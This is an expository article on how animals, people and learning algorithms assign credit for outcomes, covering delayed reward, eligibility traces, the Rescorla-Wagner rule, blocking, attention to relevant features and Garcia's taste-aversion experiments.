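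Damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory of places and events, had the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice*, rats with this damage pressed a lever less than normal rats when food was immediate but more when it came 20 seconds late. If the hippocampus helps a rat learn about the chamber, damage to it could weaken the rat's association between the chamber and food, which is the main competitor to the association between the lever and food.

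An animal may experience a shorter delay than the one the experimenter sets. A rat can press the lever again while it waits, so with a 20-second delay its latest press may come only a few seconds before the food. Cardinal and Cheung therefore measured the actual delays, and found that the damage still made rats more sensitive to delay after allowing for differences in these times. Repeated pressing is one reason why rats may learn to press a lever despite longer delays than they can tolerate in Grice's task. Another is that Grice's rats had to remember which of two colours they had just chosen, while a rat at a lever only has to press it more often.

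### What happens during the wait

The psychologist Samuel Revusky argued that events during a delay compete for credit. Between event A and event B, a rat sees, hears and does many other things, which experimenters tend to overlook when they study whether it connects the two. The rat may link A with what comes next, or B with what came just before, and both links make it harder to connect A with B. If so, an animal should learn better when it spends the delay somewhere that has little to do with the task.

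Bow Tong Lett, also a psychologist, tested a remedy. Her rats chose the left or right arm of a T-shaped maze, and she immediately returned them to their home cages, whichever arm they chose. After the delay, she put each rat in the start box, where it found food if its choice had been correct. Barnes reports that rats learned this way with delays of one to eight minutes, and of an hour in a later study. In another experiment, every rat waited two minutes, but some spent the first 15 or 60 seconds in the arm they had chosen before going home. The longer they stayed in that arm, the worse they did.

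Barnes's experiment kept the delay at one minute for three groups of rats and varied only where they waited. The rats that waited in the home cage learned, and those that waited in the start box did not. Results for the third group, which waited in a separate chamber that looked like the start box, fell in between. The record of the choice had the same time to fade in all three groups, so fading cannot explain the difference.

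These results fit Revusky's theory, but Lett suggested another possible explanation, that returning to the start box reminds the rat of its choice. The rat then remembers the choice when it gets the food. A rat that has sat in the start box for the whole minute gets no such reminder.

A striking event immediately after a choice can also help animals learn when the reward is delayed. *Marking in a Visual Operant Discrimination in Pigeons* (Edgar, 1984) reviews experiments by Lieberman, McIntosh and Thomas in which rats had to wait two minutes for their reward. Just after choosing, some rats got a two-second light or burst of noise, some were lifted by the experimenter, and a control group had no such event. Only the control group failed to learn.

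These events could not have worked as secondary rewards, because they followed wrong choices as well as right ones. Greater alertness does not explain the benefit either, because in two other experiments rats learned significantly more slowly when the striking event came 30 seconds after the choice instead of immediately. Lieberman and colleagues proposed that a surprising event makes an animal search its memory for what just happened, and that this search marks the choice, so the animal is more likely to recall it when the food arrives.

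Marking does not always work. In eight of Edgar's experiments, a marker did not help pigeons choose between visual cues that appeared at the start of each trial. It clearly helped in a version where the cues stayed on all the time and nothing signalled the start of a trial. This may be because a cue that appears suddenly already attracts as much attention as a marker can.

### Cues that end before the outcome

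The same problem arises when an animal doesn't have to act, only learn that a cue predicts an outcome. In *trace conditioning*, an empty interval separates the cue from the outcome, whereas in the more usual procedure the cue lasts until the outcome arrives and the two overlap. Pavlov found it difficult, and sometimes impossible, to establish a response without this overlap, as Pasquali (1979) recounts in *Contiguity and Informational Variables in Classical Conditioning*. He assumed that when conditioning did work without it, some trace of the cue had to persist in the nervous system until the outcome came.

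Time still has some effect when there is an overlapping cue. In *Delay of Reinforcement Versus Rate of Reinforcement in Pavlovian Conditioning*, mice responded at a lower rate to cues that led to a reward after 40 seconds than to cues that led to one after 10. The interval between rewards can also affect how fast animals learn.

*Trace conditioning* (Rivi, Ponkshe and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that trace conditioning can occur without the complex brain and hippocampus that researchers long thought it needed. Fruit flies, honeybees and the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 nerve cells, can learn across gaps of seconds. Pond snails can connect a taste with an unpleasant outcome over minutes or hours, but taste is a special case in other animals too.

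Experiments on flies also show that the brain's record of a cue can be fragile. Rivi and colleagues describe experiments in which a fly saw a cue and then waited for the outcome. Certain cells in its brain stayed active after the cue had gone. Brief puffs of air during the gap weakened this activity, and the fly learned less. Distractors also impair this kind of learning, called trace conditioning, in honeybees. So an event during the gap can impair learning by disturbing the record of the real cause, even if the animal never mistakes that event for the cause.

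### Eligibility traces in algorithms

In the simple form of TD learning, a prediction error changes only the value of the situation that the learner has just left. An *eligibility trace* lets the same error change the values of earlier situations too. The algorithm keeps a number $e(s)$ for every situation $s$. On each step, all these numbers shrink, and the number for the current situation goes up by 1:

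$$e(s) \leftarrow \gamma\lambda\, e(s) + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is the current situation} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When the learner then computes its prediction error $\delta$, it corrects every value in proportion to its trace:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta\, e(s)$$

The new parameter $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how long the traces last. If $\lambda$ is 0, only the current situation has a trace, and the method is the same as the simple one. If $\lambda$ is 1, traces fade at the rate set by the discount factor $\gamma$ alone.

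An animal passes through four situations and then gets a reward of 1, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$ as before. Without traces, situation 1 gained no value until the fourth run, and then only 0.0625. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the traces of the four situations when the reward arrives are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The error is 1, so after one run the situations' values are about 0.36, 0.41, 0.45 and 0.5.

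Traces reduce the number of repetitions needed, but they give the most credit to the most recent event. Suppose the berry was the first of 21 events and $\lambda$ is again 0.9. Its trace has decayed to 0.12 when the bird falls ill, so the last event of the day gets about eight times as much blame. The bird will also lower the value of bathing and of the caterpillars, and it needs more days on which it bathes and stays healthy to correct this.

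### A task that only a trace can solve

In most laboratory tasks, an animal could use either traces or a chain of predictions. *A State-Transition-Free Delayed-Feedback Task Elicits Heterogeneous Human Responses* (Hirata, Sato and colleagues, 2025) describes a task, and its results, that Yutaro Sato and colleagues designed for chimpanzees and in which a chain is little use. A chimpanzee touched one of two pictures on a screen. One picture brought food immediately, and another never brought food. A third brought food only later, the next time it appeared together with the worthless picture. The order of trials was random and did not depend on the chimpanzee's choices, so the situation right after a good choice was no better than the one after a bad choice.

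Two of the five chimpanzees learned to prefer the picture with the delayed reward, but they could have done so without linking a touch to food that came later. If a chimpanzee touched that picture again on the trial when the earlier food was due, the food seemed to follow the new touch at once. Touching the picture several times before the food was due earned only one reward, which could have made the picture look less valuable to the three chimpanzees that failed.

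The 2025 version for people closed both gaps. It used six shapes in three fixed pairs:

- In A or B, choosing A earned a point immediately.
- In C or D, neither choice earned anything at once, but each choice of C earned a point on a later trial.
- In E or F, the point from C arrived, whichever of the two shapes the person chose.

The point came one to five trials after the choice, and three on average. Forty students and researchers at Kyoto University did up to 501 trials without being told the rules. Of these, 38 learned to choose A more than 80% of the time. But the group chose C on only 49.5% of the trials where it appeared, almost exactly what guessing would give.

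Participants varied widely around this average. Nine reached the criterion for having learned, which was choosing C at least eight times in each of two successive sets of ten trials. Afterwards, only one of the nine could describe the task correctly. Four gave a partly correct description, and the other four mentioned no link between C and the later point. Eight other participants chose D just as consistently, although D never earned anything, so some of the nine may have reached the criterion by chance. The four who mentioned no link had therefore not necessarily learned it without knowing.

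The task itself was not too difficult. When Hirata and colleagues explained the structure to ten new participants, without saying which shape was which, all ten reached the criterion, typically after about 105 trials. In an earlier experiment by Tanaka and colleagues, people learned within two sessions about gains and losses of money that came three trials late. The Kyoto participants may have gone wrong partly because they were looking for simple rules. For example, some thought that a shape's position on the screen mattered.

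Hirata and colleagues also ran the task on two standard learning algorithms with eligibility traces. With $\lambda = 0.5$, both learned to choose C as well as A. With $\lambda = 0.01$, both learned only A. The algorithms multiply a trace by $\lambda$ on each trial, so after three trials it has 12.5% of its strength when $\lambda = 0.5$ and a millionth when $\lambda = 0.01$. The algorithms' choices largely overlapped with the participants'. But the researchers picked the settings by hand, and a standard algorithm of this kind cannot explain why some people came to prefer D. The simulations show that a trace is enough to solve the task, but they don't establish that people solved it that way.

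### Eligibility traces in synapses

A brain could store an eligibility trace in its *synapses*, the connections between nerve cells. Bech and colleagues describe how this might work in the striatum. When an unexpected reward raises dopamine, certain synapses there become stronger, but only if they were active shortly before. The activity leaves a temporary chemical mark, and dopamine turns it into a lasting change. In the algorithm, the mark corresponds to $e(s)$ and the dopamine to $\delta$.

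In 2014, Sho Yagishita and colleagues measured how long the mark lasts. They used one beam of light to activate single synapses in slices of mouse brain that included the nucleus accumbens, and another to make dopamine fibres release dopamine at a chosen moment. The tiny outgrowths on which the synapses sit grew only if the dopamine came between about 0.3 and 2 seconds after the activity.

Researchers have since found traces in other parts of the brain. In 2015, Kaiwen He and colleagues reported that synapses in the cortex have separate traces for strengthening and weakening, both lasting seconds. In 2017, Katie Bittner and colleagues found that one strong burst of activity in a cell of the hippocampus could strengthen connections that were active several seconds before or after it. A record of past causes would not include the later activity, so this mechanism may serve a different purpose.

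A window of two seconds fits the steep loss of learning in Grice's experiment quite well. It is far too short to explain how a rat learns to press a lever for food that arrives 32 seconds later, and Lett's one-hour delay is 1,800 times as long as the window. Repeating the experience does not help, because each time the mark is gone before the reward arrives.

Something else must carry the information across longer gaps. Nerve cells could stay active after the event, as they do in flies, and so keep renewing the mark. This may be why rats in Cardinal and Cheung's task needed the core of the nucleus accumbens for delays five or ten times longer than Yagishita's window. Campbell and colleagues found cells in this region that stayed active while mice waited for dopamine stimulation. Alternatively, the animal might recall the event when the outcome arrives, which would reactivate the relevant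 cells. Lasting activity could plausibly cover seconds or minutes, but an animal could hardly keep the cells for every event of the past few hours active in case one of those events matters.

### Superstitious pigeons

A learner with short traces credits whatever happened just before a reward, even if the two were unrelated. B. F. Skinner thought he had seen this in pigeons. *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (Skinner, 1948) describes how he put hungry birds in a cage where a clock presented food for five seconds at regular intervals, regardless of what they did. Six of the eight birds developed clear habits. One turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like a pendulum.

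Skinner argued that each bird happened to be doing something when food appeared, and the food made it do this more often. The bird was then more likely to be doing it when food appeared again. The interval between feedings had to be short, because a pigeon behaves in much the same way each time just after eating, but its behaviour varies more as time passes. Food every 15 seconds was very effective, and food once a minute was much less so.

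Once a habit formed, it was hard to get rid of. One bird learned to hop from side to side and kept hopping for many hours while it got food once a minute. After Skinner stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it had almost stopped. When he later extinguished the hopping again and brought the food back, the bird began walking around the cage instead and never returned to hopping.

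The people in the Kyoto experiment did something similar. Their choice between E and F made no difference, yet 26 of the 40 clearly favoured one of the two. An early coincidence could have started these preferences, but in most cases the points did not sustain them. Only four of the 26 had received significantly more points straight after choosing their favourite, and seven had received more after choosing the other shape.

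In 1971, John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated Skinner's experiment, feeding pigeons every 12 seconds and recording what they did second by second. Soon after eating, the birds did various things, such as turning or moving along the walls. As the next feeding approached, nearly all of them pecked. If each bird had repeated whatever it happened to be doing when food came, different birds should have been doing different things as feeding approached.

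The way the pecking developed was also a problem for Skinner's account. Early in training, the birds usually had their heads in the food hopper when food arrived. Food should have strengthened this habit, but pecking replaced it. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that pigeons peck when they expect food, much as other pigeons pecked at a lit disc that predicted grain even when pecking cancelled it. Skinner's turning and head-swinging birds may have been doing what pigeons do when food is unlikely. On this interpretation, the birds had learned when food would come and did not credit their own movements for it.

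## How a learner finds which features of a situation mattered

A learner has to find the right feature as well as the right moment. Suppose the bird at the stream can notice ten features, such as red berries, a bitter taste, running water or another bird, each either present or absent. There are then $2^{10}$ = 1,024 possible situations. If a rule for predicting illness can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, there are $3^{10}$ = 59,049 possible rules. With twenty features, there are about a million situations and 3.5 billion rules.

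The bird could learn a separate value for every situation. Its illness would then lower the value of one of the 1,024. If it found the same berries again with no other bird nearby, the bird would have learned nothing about this new situation. At ten situations a day, it would need more than three months to experience all 1,024, even if none repeated.

The bird could instead blame every feature that was present. It could then make predictions in most new situations, but many of those predictions would be wrong. Suppose red berries always make the bird ill, and it finds and eats them on half its visits to the stream. It would then fall ill on half those visits, and would learn to treat the harmless stream as half as dangerous as the berries.

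A bird with a perfect memory could rule out rules quickly if exactly one were true. After one illness, the 1,024 rules that fit that situation remain. If the situation before a second illness matches the first in five features, 32 rules remain, and if a third matches both in only two of those five, four remain. But a bird sometimes falls ill for an unrelated reason, and a single such illness could make it reject the true rule. It needs a method that tolerates unrelated illnesses and doesn't require a list of 59,049 rules.

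### Cues that share one prediction error

In 1972, the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule in which cues compete for credit:

$$\Delta V = \alpha\beta(\lambda - \Sigma V)$$

- $\Delta V$ is the change in a cue's *associative strength*, or how strongly it predicts the outcome, on one trial.
- $\alpha$ is the cue's *salience*, or how noticeable it is, from 0 to 1.
- $\beta$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1 that depends on the outcome.
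- $\lambda$ is the largest strength that the outcome can support. It is 0 if the outcome doesn't occur. It has nothing to do with the $\lambda$ of eligibility traces.
- $\Sigma V$ is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present.

Each cue's strength changes according to how far the sum of all the cues' predictions was from the outcome, so a cue gains little strength if the others already predict that outcome.

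Suppose a noise comes before a shock on ten trials, with $\alpha\beta = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 1$. The noise reaches a strength of 0.89. When a light then appears with the noise, the error on the next trial is only 0.11, and the light gains a fifth of that, about 0.02. The table compares this light with one that appeared with the noise from the start.

| Trials with light and noise together | Strength of light after noise training | Strength of light without noise training |
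|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.49 |

The light comes before the same number of shocks in both columns. In the middle column, the learner barely associates the light with the shock because the noise had already made the shock predictable, an effect called *blocking*.

### Blocking in rats

One of the rule's main successes was explaining blocking, which the psychologist Leon Kamin had reported in the late 1960s. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, and then paired a noise with shock. A frightened rat presses less, so he measured fear by comparing pressing during a cue with pressing just before it. On his scale, 0.5 means the cue had no effect and 0 means the rat stopped pressing.

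After 16 pairings of noise and shock, Kamin added a light to the noise for eight more. When he then presented the light alone, the rats scored 0.45, so they hardly feared it. Rats that had received only the eight pairings with both cues scored 0.05. A third group heard only the noise before all 24 shocks and first saw the light in the test. They scored 0.44, so the first group seemed to have learned almost nothing about the light. But when Kamin also made the shock stronger when he added the light, rats did learn to fear the light. The rule explains this too, because a stronger shock has a higher $\lambda$ and is again partly a surprise.

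Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used blocking in 2013 to test whether dopamine acts as the prediction error. They trained rats to expect sugar water after a sound, then added a light. Normally the rats would learn little about the light, because the sound already predicted the sugar water. But when the researchers activated dopamine neurons as the sugar water arrived, the rats learned about the light, as they should if dopamine signals that a reward is better than expected.

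Blocking may be less reliable than textbooks suggest. In 2016, Elisa Maes and colleagues reported 15 experiments in which they failed to find it in rodents, although their procedures were very similar or identical to published ones. They suspected that journals had mostly published the successes. Fabian Soto replied that current theories predict such failures when an animal treats the two cues as a single pattern, which is more likely if the cues are similar. Maes and colleagues answered that the failures were still surprising. If Soto is right, the failures are compatible with learning from errors, but an experimenter needs to know how an animal perceives two cues before predicting whether one will block the other.

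### Overshadowing and relative validity

Two new cues can also weaken each other, an effect called *overshadowing*. Pavlov trained a dog with touch and cold applied to its skin at the same time. Afterwards, the touch alone produced plenty of saliva and the cold alone none, although a dog can learn about cold when it is the only cue. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, two new cues divide $\lambda$ in proportion to their salience, so if the touch has a salience of 0.8 and the cold 0.2, they end up with strengths of 0.8 and 0.2. A bird that eats a bright red, faintly bitter berry would therefore learn mainly about the colour, even if the taste was just as good a warning.

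In 1968, Wagner and colleagues tested whether an animal learns about a cue from how often the outcome follows it, or from how well it predicts the outcome compared with other cues. A light appeared on every trial, together with one of two tones. For one group, the outcome always followed the first tone and never followed the second. For the other group, it followed each tone half the time. The outcome therefore followed the light on half the trials in both groups, but animals responded to the light much less when the tones reliably predicted the outcome. This *relative validity* effect appeared in rats pressing a lever for food, rats learning a fear response and rabbits learning to blink.

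To explain this result, the rule needs the extra assumption that trials with the outcome change strengths faster than trials without it. If all three cues are equally salient and both kinds of trial change strengths equally fast, the light reaches a strength of 0.33 in both groups. If trials with the outcome change strengths twice as fast, the light reaches about 0.44 with the uninformative tones and 0.33 with the informative ones. Rescorla and Wagner did make this assumption, but blocking supports their rule more directly because the rule explains blocking without it.

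The surroundings can compete with a cue as well, as the experiments on delayed food suggested for the rat's chamber. Cesarano (2026), in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, notes that if the surroundings count as a cue, then under certain conditions the rule gives a response the strength

$$\Delta P = P(O \mid R) - P(O \mid \text{not } R)$$

where $P(O \mid R)$ is the probability of the outcome after the response and $P(O \mid \text{not } R)$ its probability otherwise. If a bird falls ill after 80% of meals of red berries and 30% of other meals, the surroundings take a strength of 0.3 and eating red berries takes the remaining 0.5.

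### When only a combination counts

Suppose berries are poisonous only if they are both red and bitter, and berries with just one of these features are harmless. The Rescorla-Wagner rule can't represent this, because it adds up the strengths of the cues. If red and bitter each have a strength of 0, the rule also predicts no poison when they occur together. If the bird meets all three kinds of berry equally often, each strength settles at about 0.33, so the bird is too wary of the harmless berries and not wary enough of the poisonous ones.

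Animals can learn such combinations. In 1943, Charles Woodbury trained dogs to respond to two buzzers together but not to either one alone, and trained others to do the reverse. A simple way to model this is to add a *configural cue*, which is present only when the combination is. "Red and bitter" can then acquire a strength of 1 while red and bitter each stay at 0.

Ten features give 45 pairs, 120 groups of three and 1,013 combinations of two or more in all. An animal that gave each combination its own strength would have almost as much to learn as one that learned about 1,024 situations separately. It could instead begin with single features and add combinations only when its predictions keep failing. People do something similar in small, stable tasks, where they first learn the values of features and gradually move towards values for whole objects.

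### Which cues deserve attention

In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a cue's salience $\alpha$ never changes. But animals learn more slowly about a cue that they have experienced many times without any outcome, an effect called *latent inhibition*. The rule can't explain this, because when nothing predicts an outcome and none comes, the error is zero, and the animal should later learn about the cue as quickly as if it were new.

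The psychologist Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals learn how much attention to pay to each cue. A cue gains attention if it predicts the outcome better than the other cues present, and loses attention if it doesn't. An experienced bird would attend to the colour of berries because colour has been a good predictor before. In 1980, John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall argued that an animal should instead attend to cues that are still followed by surprises, because it has nothing more to learn about a cue whose consequences it already knows.

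Cesarano gives a formula for attention of Pearce and Hall's kind:

$$\alpha_t = \eta\,|\delta_{t-1}| + (1-\eta)\,\alpha_{t-1}$$

Here $|\delta_{t-1}|$ is the size of the last prediction error, and $\eta$ sets how quickly attention adjusts to recent errors. With $\eta = 0.5$, an error of 1 raises attention from 0.2 to 0.6. Two perfectly predicted trials then lower it to 0.3 and then to 0.15.

Both theories explain latent inhibition, because a cue that nothing follows is neither a good predictor nor a source of surprise. Each theory also fits evidence that the other doesn't easily explain. After people or animals learn that colour matters in a task, they usually learn about new colours faster than they learn that shape now matters, as Mackintosh's theory implies. But Hall and Pearce found in 1979 that rats trained with a tone and a weak shock were slow to learn when the shock became stronger.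 Mackintosh's theory implies that the tone should have kept their attention, because it had reliably predicted the shock.

*A hierarchical reinforcement learning model explains individual differences in attentional set shifting* (2024) shows how attention might be learned from errors. The study modelled people's choices in a standard test in which the relevant dimension, such as colour, eventually changes. Each dimension contains individual features, such as red. The best model learned values for these features, and learned how much attention to give each dimension by tracking how accurate its features' values were. Attention then affected both what the model chose and what it learned. This resembles Mackintosh's idea but applies to whole dimensions, so a learner that discovers that red matters is also prepared to learn about blue.

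### Inferring a hidden cause

Animals may also infer causes that they can't observe. Gershman and Niv (2010) review research on *structure learning*, or using experience to work out how a task is organised. They suggest that people and animals use this structure to simplify learning, which would help explain why they learn so much faster than standard reinforcement learning algorithms when there are many stimuli and actions.

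If a rat learns to fear a tone that comes with a shock and then hears the tone repeatedly without one, its fear fades. The fear often returns after a few weeks, so the rat must have kept some of what it first learned. The Rescorla-Wagner rule doesn't predict this return, because it treats the fading as the tone's association with shock going back to zero. The rat might have concluded that there are two kinds of situation, one in which the tone comes with shocks and another in which it doesn't.

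Suppose a rat experiences ten tones with shocks and then ten without. If a single cause produces shocks half the time, the probability of this exact sequence is $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million. If one cause makes a shock 90% likely and a different cause, active during the last ten tones, makes it 10% likely, the probability is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. Even a rat that at first strongly favored a single cause should now believe in two. It would then keep its memory of the dangerous situation and could become afraid again if that situation seemed to return.

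This explanation predicts that fear should return less if the change is too gradual for the animal to infer a new cause. In 2013, Samuel Gershman, Yael Niv and colleagues tested this in rats by making shocks steadily rarer instead of stopping them all at once. Fear returned less in these rats than in rats whose shocks stopped abruptly, even though they had received more shocks. That result is hard to explain if the absence of shocks simply weakens the link between tone and shock.

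Inference can also explain blocking. If the noise is enough to account for the shocks, an animal has little reason to suspect the light. But exact inference takes a lot of computation, because the animal has to revise the probabilities of many possible causes after every event.

### People searching for the feature that pays

Niv's laboratory used a game called the Dimensions Task to study how people find a relevant feature. On each trial, the player chooses one of three pictures, each with its own colour, shape and texture. There are three colours, three shapes and three textures, so 27 pictures are possible. In each game, only one feature, such as red, affects the chance of earning a point. If that feature is red, choosing the red picture earns a point 75% of the time, and choosing either of the others does so 25% of the time. The player knows when a new game begins, but has to discover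 the feature by trial and error.

Niv, Daniel and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning in Multidimensional Environments Relies on Attention Mechanisms*, combined this task with brain imaging. Jaskir (2017), in *Learning How to Learn*, describes the models they compared, which ranged from a naive learner to a statistically optimal one. The model that best predicted people's choices learned a value $W$ for each of the nine features and added up the three values to get the value $V$ of a picture. After each choice, it updated the features of the chosen picture and let the other six values fade:

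$$W(f) \leftarrow \begin{cases} W(f) + \eta\,[R - V(\text{chosen picture})] & \text{if } f \text{ is in the chosen picture} \\ (1-d)\,W(f) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$R$ is 1 for a point and 0 otherwise, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $d$ is the rate of forgetting. The first line is the Rescorla-Wagner rule again, because all three chosen features share one error.

An example with $\eta = 0.2$ and $d = 0.5$ shows how this singles out a feature. A player chooses a red triangle with dots and gets a point, so red, triangle and dots each rise from 0 to 0.2. The player then chooses a plaid red circle and gets another point. The error is now 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so red rises to 0.36, the highest of the five features, while circle and plaid rise to 0.16. Triangle and dots fade to 0.1.

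A statistically optimal, or *Bayesian*, learner calculates the probability that each feature is the one that matters. After the same two trials, it gives red a probability of 0.36 and triangle and circle 0.12 each, because each shape was present for only one of the two points. The forgetful model ranks the circle above the triangle because the player chose it more recently. Forgetting discards evidence, but it keeps the learner's attention on the few features it has recently chosen.

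### Changing what people learn

A model can predict people's choices well without working the way people do, so Geana and Niv (2014), in *Causal Model Comparison Shows That Human Representation Learning Is Not Bayesian*, used two learning models to interfere with learning. Twenty-five students first played 12 ordinary games, which a computer used to fit a feature-learning model and a Bayesian model to each student. Both models included forgetting. During 40 more games, the computer used one of the models to track what the student seemed to believe, and rearranged the features on every other trial from the fourth to the thirtieth.

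To help the student, it put the most highly valued colour, shape and texture in three different pictures, so the student could test each separately. To hinder the student, it put all three in the same picture, so the student could not tell which one deserved the credit for a point. Rearranging the features should have an effect only if the model was right about which features the student valued.

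When the computer used the feature-learning model, students learned about 30% more games if it was trying to help than if it was trying to hinder. They also did better in the last six trials, after the computer had stopped interfering, and were more confident in their answers. When the computer used the Bayesian model, helping and hindering made no reliable difference. This is stronger evidence for the feature-learning model than a good fit to past choices would be, but it counts only against this particular Bayesian model, and people could still be using a rougher form of inference.

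### Attention while people choose and learn

Leong, Radulescu and colleagues (2017) measured attention directly in *Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments*. They showed 25 people pictures that combined a famous face, a landmark and a tool, and changed the relevant feature every 25 trials. An eye tracker recorded where people looked, while a brain scanner measured how strongly their brains responded to each category. The researchers combined these measures into three attention weights for each trial, one for each category.

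They then compared four models, in which attention affected choice, learning, both or neither. Suppose a person gives 80% of their attention to tools and 10% each to faces and landmarks, and that a wrench has a value of 0.5 while the other features have none. In the model where attention affects both, the picture with the wrench has a value of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If it earns a point, the error is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.5, the wrench's value rises by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the values of the face and the landmark rise by 0.03 each.

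This model was the best for 21 of the 25 people, and by the end of a game it could predict their choices about 70% of the time. Its prediction errors also matched activity in the striatum better than those of the other models. A person who attends only to faces has three possibilities to learn about instead of 27, but may be attending to the wrong dimension. People learned an average of only 11.3 games out of 25, by the strict standard of choosing correctly on each of the last five trials.

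People also learned what to attend to. The dimension they attended to most contained the feature with the highest learned value on 61% of trials, and on 72% of the trials where their attention was most concentrated. They switched their attention to another dimension on about a third of trials, more often after several trials without a point. Learned value explained their attention better than a simple record of recent points or choices did. This fits Mackintosh's theory, but people knew that two of the three dimensions were irrelevant and had been told to try to ignore them, so the task was unlikely to produce evidence for Pearce and Hall's theory.

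Both theories could be right, but about different moments. Leong and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal that animals should attend to the best predictors when they choose, and to the most uncertain features when they learn from the result. In their experiment, a model with separate attention weights for choosing and learning did slightly better than one with the same weights for both. But the result was on the screen for only half a second, which is a short time to measure attention.

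Attention in this experiment varied on its own, so the results don't prove that it caused the learning. People may look at what they have already decided to choose. Vartak, Jeurissen and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of attention and reward on the learning of stimulus-response associations*, gave people several features that each indicated the correct response, so following any of them would have earned the reward. People learned the right responses only to the features they attended to, even though the others were also present and predictive when the reward came.

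### Testing one idea at a time

People can also test explicit hypotheses. A player might suspect that red matters, choose red for several trials, and switch to circles if red doesn't earn points. *Learning what is relevant for rewards via value-based serial hypothesis testing* (2020) found evidence for both this strategy and the gradual learning of feature values. People tended to test one hypothesis at a time when they knew that few dimensions mattered, and relied more on feature values when they knew that more did.

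The number of possible rules may explain the difference. With three dimensions of three features each, there are nine rules that require one feature, but 27 that require two and another 27 that require three. A learner can test nine rules in turn, but when there are many more, a record of which features have tended to bring reward gives a better idea of what to try next. People in the study used what they knew about the number of relevant dimensions to decide which hypotheses to consider, but they did not make full use of what they had been told about the chances of reward.

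### How brains and networks pick out what matters

Niv and colleagues found that choosing the relevant dimension involved the intraparietal sulcus, the precuneus and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which help control attention. Leong and colleagues found that areas like these became more active when people switched attention to a new dimension, but not in the trials leading up to it. So these areas probably carry out the switch, while something else tracks the failures that prompt it. Damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex can disturb credit assignment.

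Other animals can also learn from reward what to look for. In *Learning attentional templates for value-based decision-making* (2024), monkeys had to find the best match to a set of features they were never shown, and used rewards to work out what the features were. The study concludes that the brain learns what to attend to in much the same way as it learns simpler associations. *Animal Learning in a Multidimensional Discrimination Task* (2018) explained animals' choices well by giving each dimension its own weight, but the weights changed over training quite differently from those in people, so attention may not always develop as it did in Leong's experiment. The difference may be partly because the study inferred the weights from each day's choices instead of measuring attention on each trial.

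*Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species* (2025) applied Leong's four models to rats. The rats' task had four features that could matter: what they saw, what they heard, where they had gone before and whether they had been rewarded there. The researchers estimated attention from the rats' head movements and from the strategy each rat seemed to be following. A rat that attends only to the light reduces its problem from four dimensions to one, so it can learn a rule such as "follow the light" instead of a separate response to every combination of light, sound and history.

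Artificial neural networks can solve this kind of problem in two ways. In *lazy* learning, the network's inner layer mixes the features in many random combinations and hardly changes during training, while the output layer learns which mixtures predict the right answer. In *rich* learning, the inner layer itself changes to represent relevant features strongly and irrelevant ones weakly. Lazy learning is quick and can handle combinations such as red and bitter, but it is less robust. In tasks where the relevant feature depends on the context, brain scans of people and recordings from monkeys' prefrontal cortex look more like rich learning.

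The problems of finding the right feature and the right moment also affect each other. Cesarano proposes a formula for the average amount learned from a response, which multiplies several factors, including $\Delta P$, the attention term $\alpha_t$, the value of the reward and the strength of the eligibility trace when the first reliable sign of reward arrives. If $\Delta P$ and the trace both fall by half, the animal learns a quarter as much. If either is zero, the animal learns nothing about the response, even from a very large reward. The formula is a hypothesis about teaching autistic people, and Cesarano proposes testing whether a more valuable reward makes less of a difference when the first sign of it comes late.

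## Inherited biases about which events cause which outcomes

Learned attention can't help an animal with its first illness, because the animal has not yet learned which features matter. Bad food makes animals ill in every generation and a passing shadow almost never does, so evolution can favor animals that connect illness with food from the start, which leaves them far fewer possible causes to consider. Animals can also inherit a bias about how far back to look for a cause, since a thorn hurts immediately but a poison may take hours to act.

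### Garcia's rats

The psychologist John Garcia came across a bias of this kind while studying low doses of radiation. His rats drank less in the radiation chamber than in their home cages. The chamber had plastic water bottles and the cages had glass ones, so Garcia suspected that the water tasted slightly different (Domjan, 2015, *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*). When he added saccharin to the chamber's water, the rats' drinking fell sharply.

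In 1966, Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats saccharin-flavoured water from a spout, and the rats' licks also set off lights and noise. The experimenters then made some rats ill with radiation or a lithium injection, and shocked the feet of others. After several trials, they tested the taste separately from the lights and noise. Garcia (1981) reports that rats that had been ill avoided the sweet water but not the "bright, noisy" water, and shocked rats did the opposite. His group found the same pattern when the cues were the taste and size of food pellets.

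The crossed result rules out two simple explanations. If taste were just more noticeable than light and noise, it should also have been the better cue for shock. If illness were just a stronger punishment than shock, rats should have learned more about both cues from illness. The Rescorla-Wagner rule has the same difficulty, because its learning rate is the product of a number for the cue, $\alpha$, and a number for the outcome, $\beta$. The results require

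$$\alpha_{\text{taste}}\,\beta_{\text{illness}} > \alpha_{\text{light}}\,\beta_{\text{illness}} \quad\text{and}\quad \alpha_{\text{taste}}\,\beta_{\text{shock}} < \alpha_{\text{light}}\,\beta_{\text{shock}}$$

The first inequality means that $\alpha_{\text{taste}}$ is larger than $\alpha_{\text{light}}$, and the second means that it is smaller. No choice of numbers satisfies both.

Domjan points out that the original experiments had no control groups. Illness might have made rats wary of any new taste, and shock might have made them wary of lights and noises, without the rats associating anything. Domjan and Van Miller found that both effects exist but are brief. The effect of shock was gone five minutes later, and the effect of lithium-induced illness was gone six hours later.

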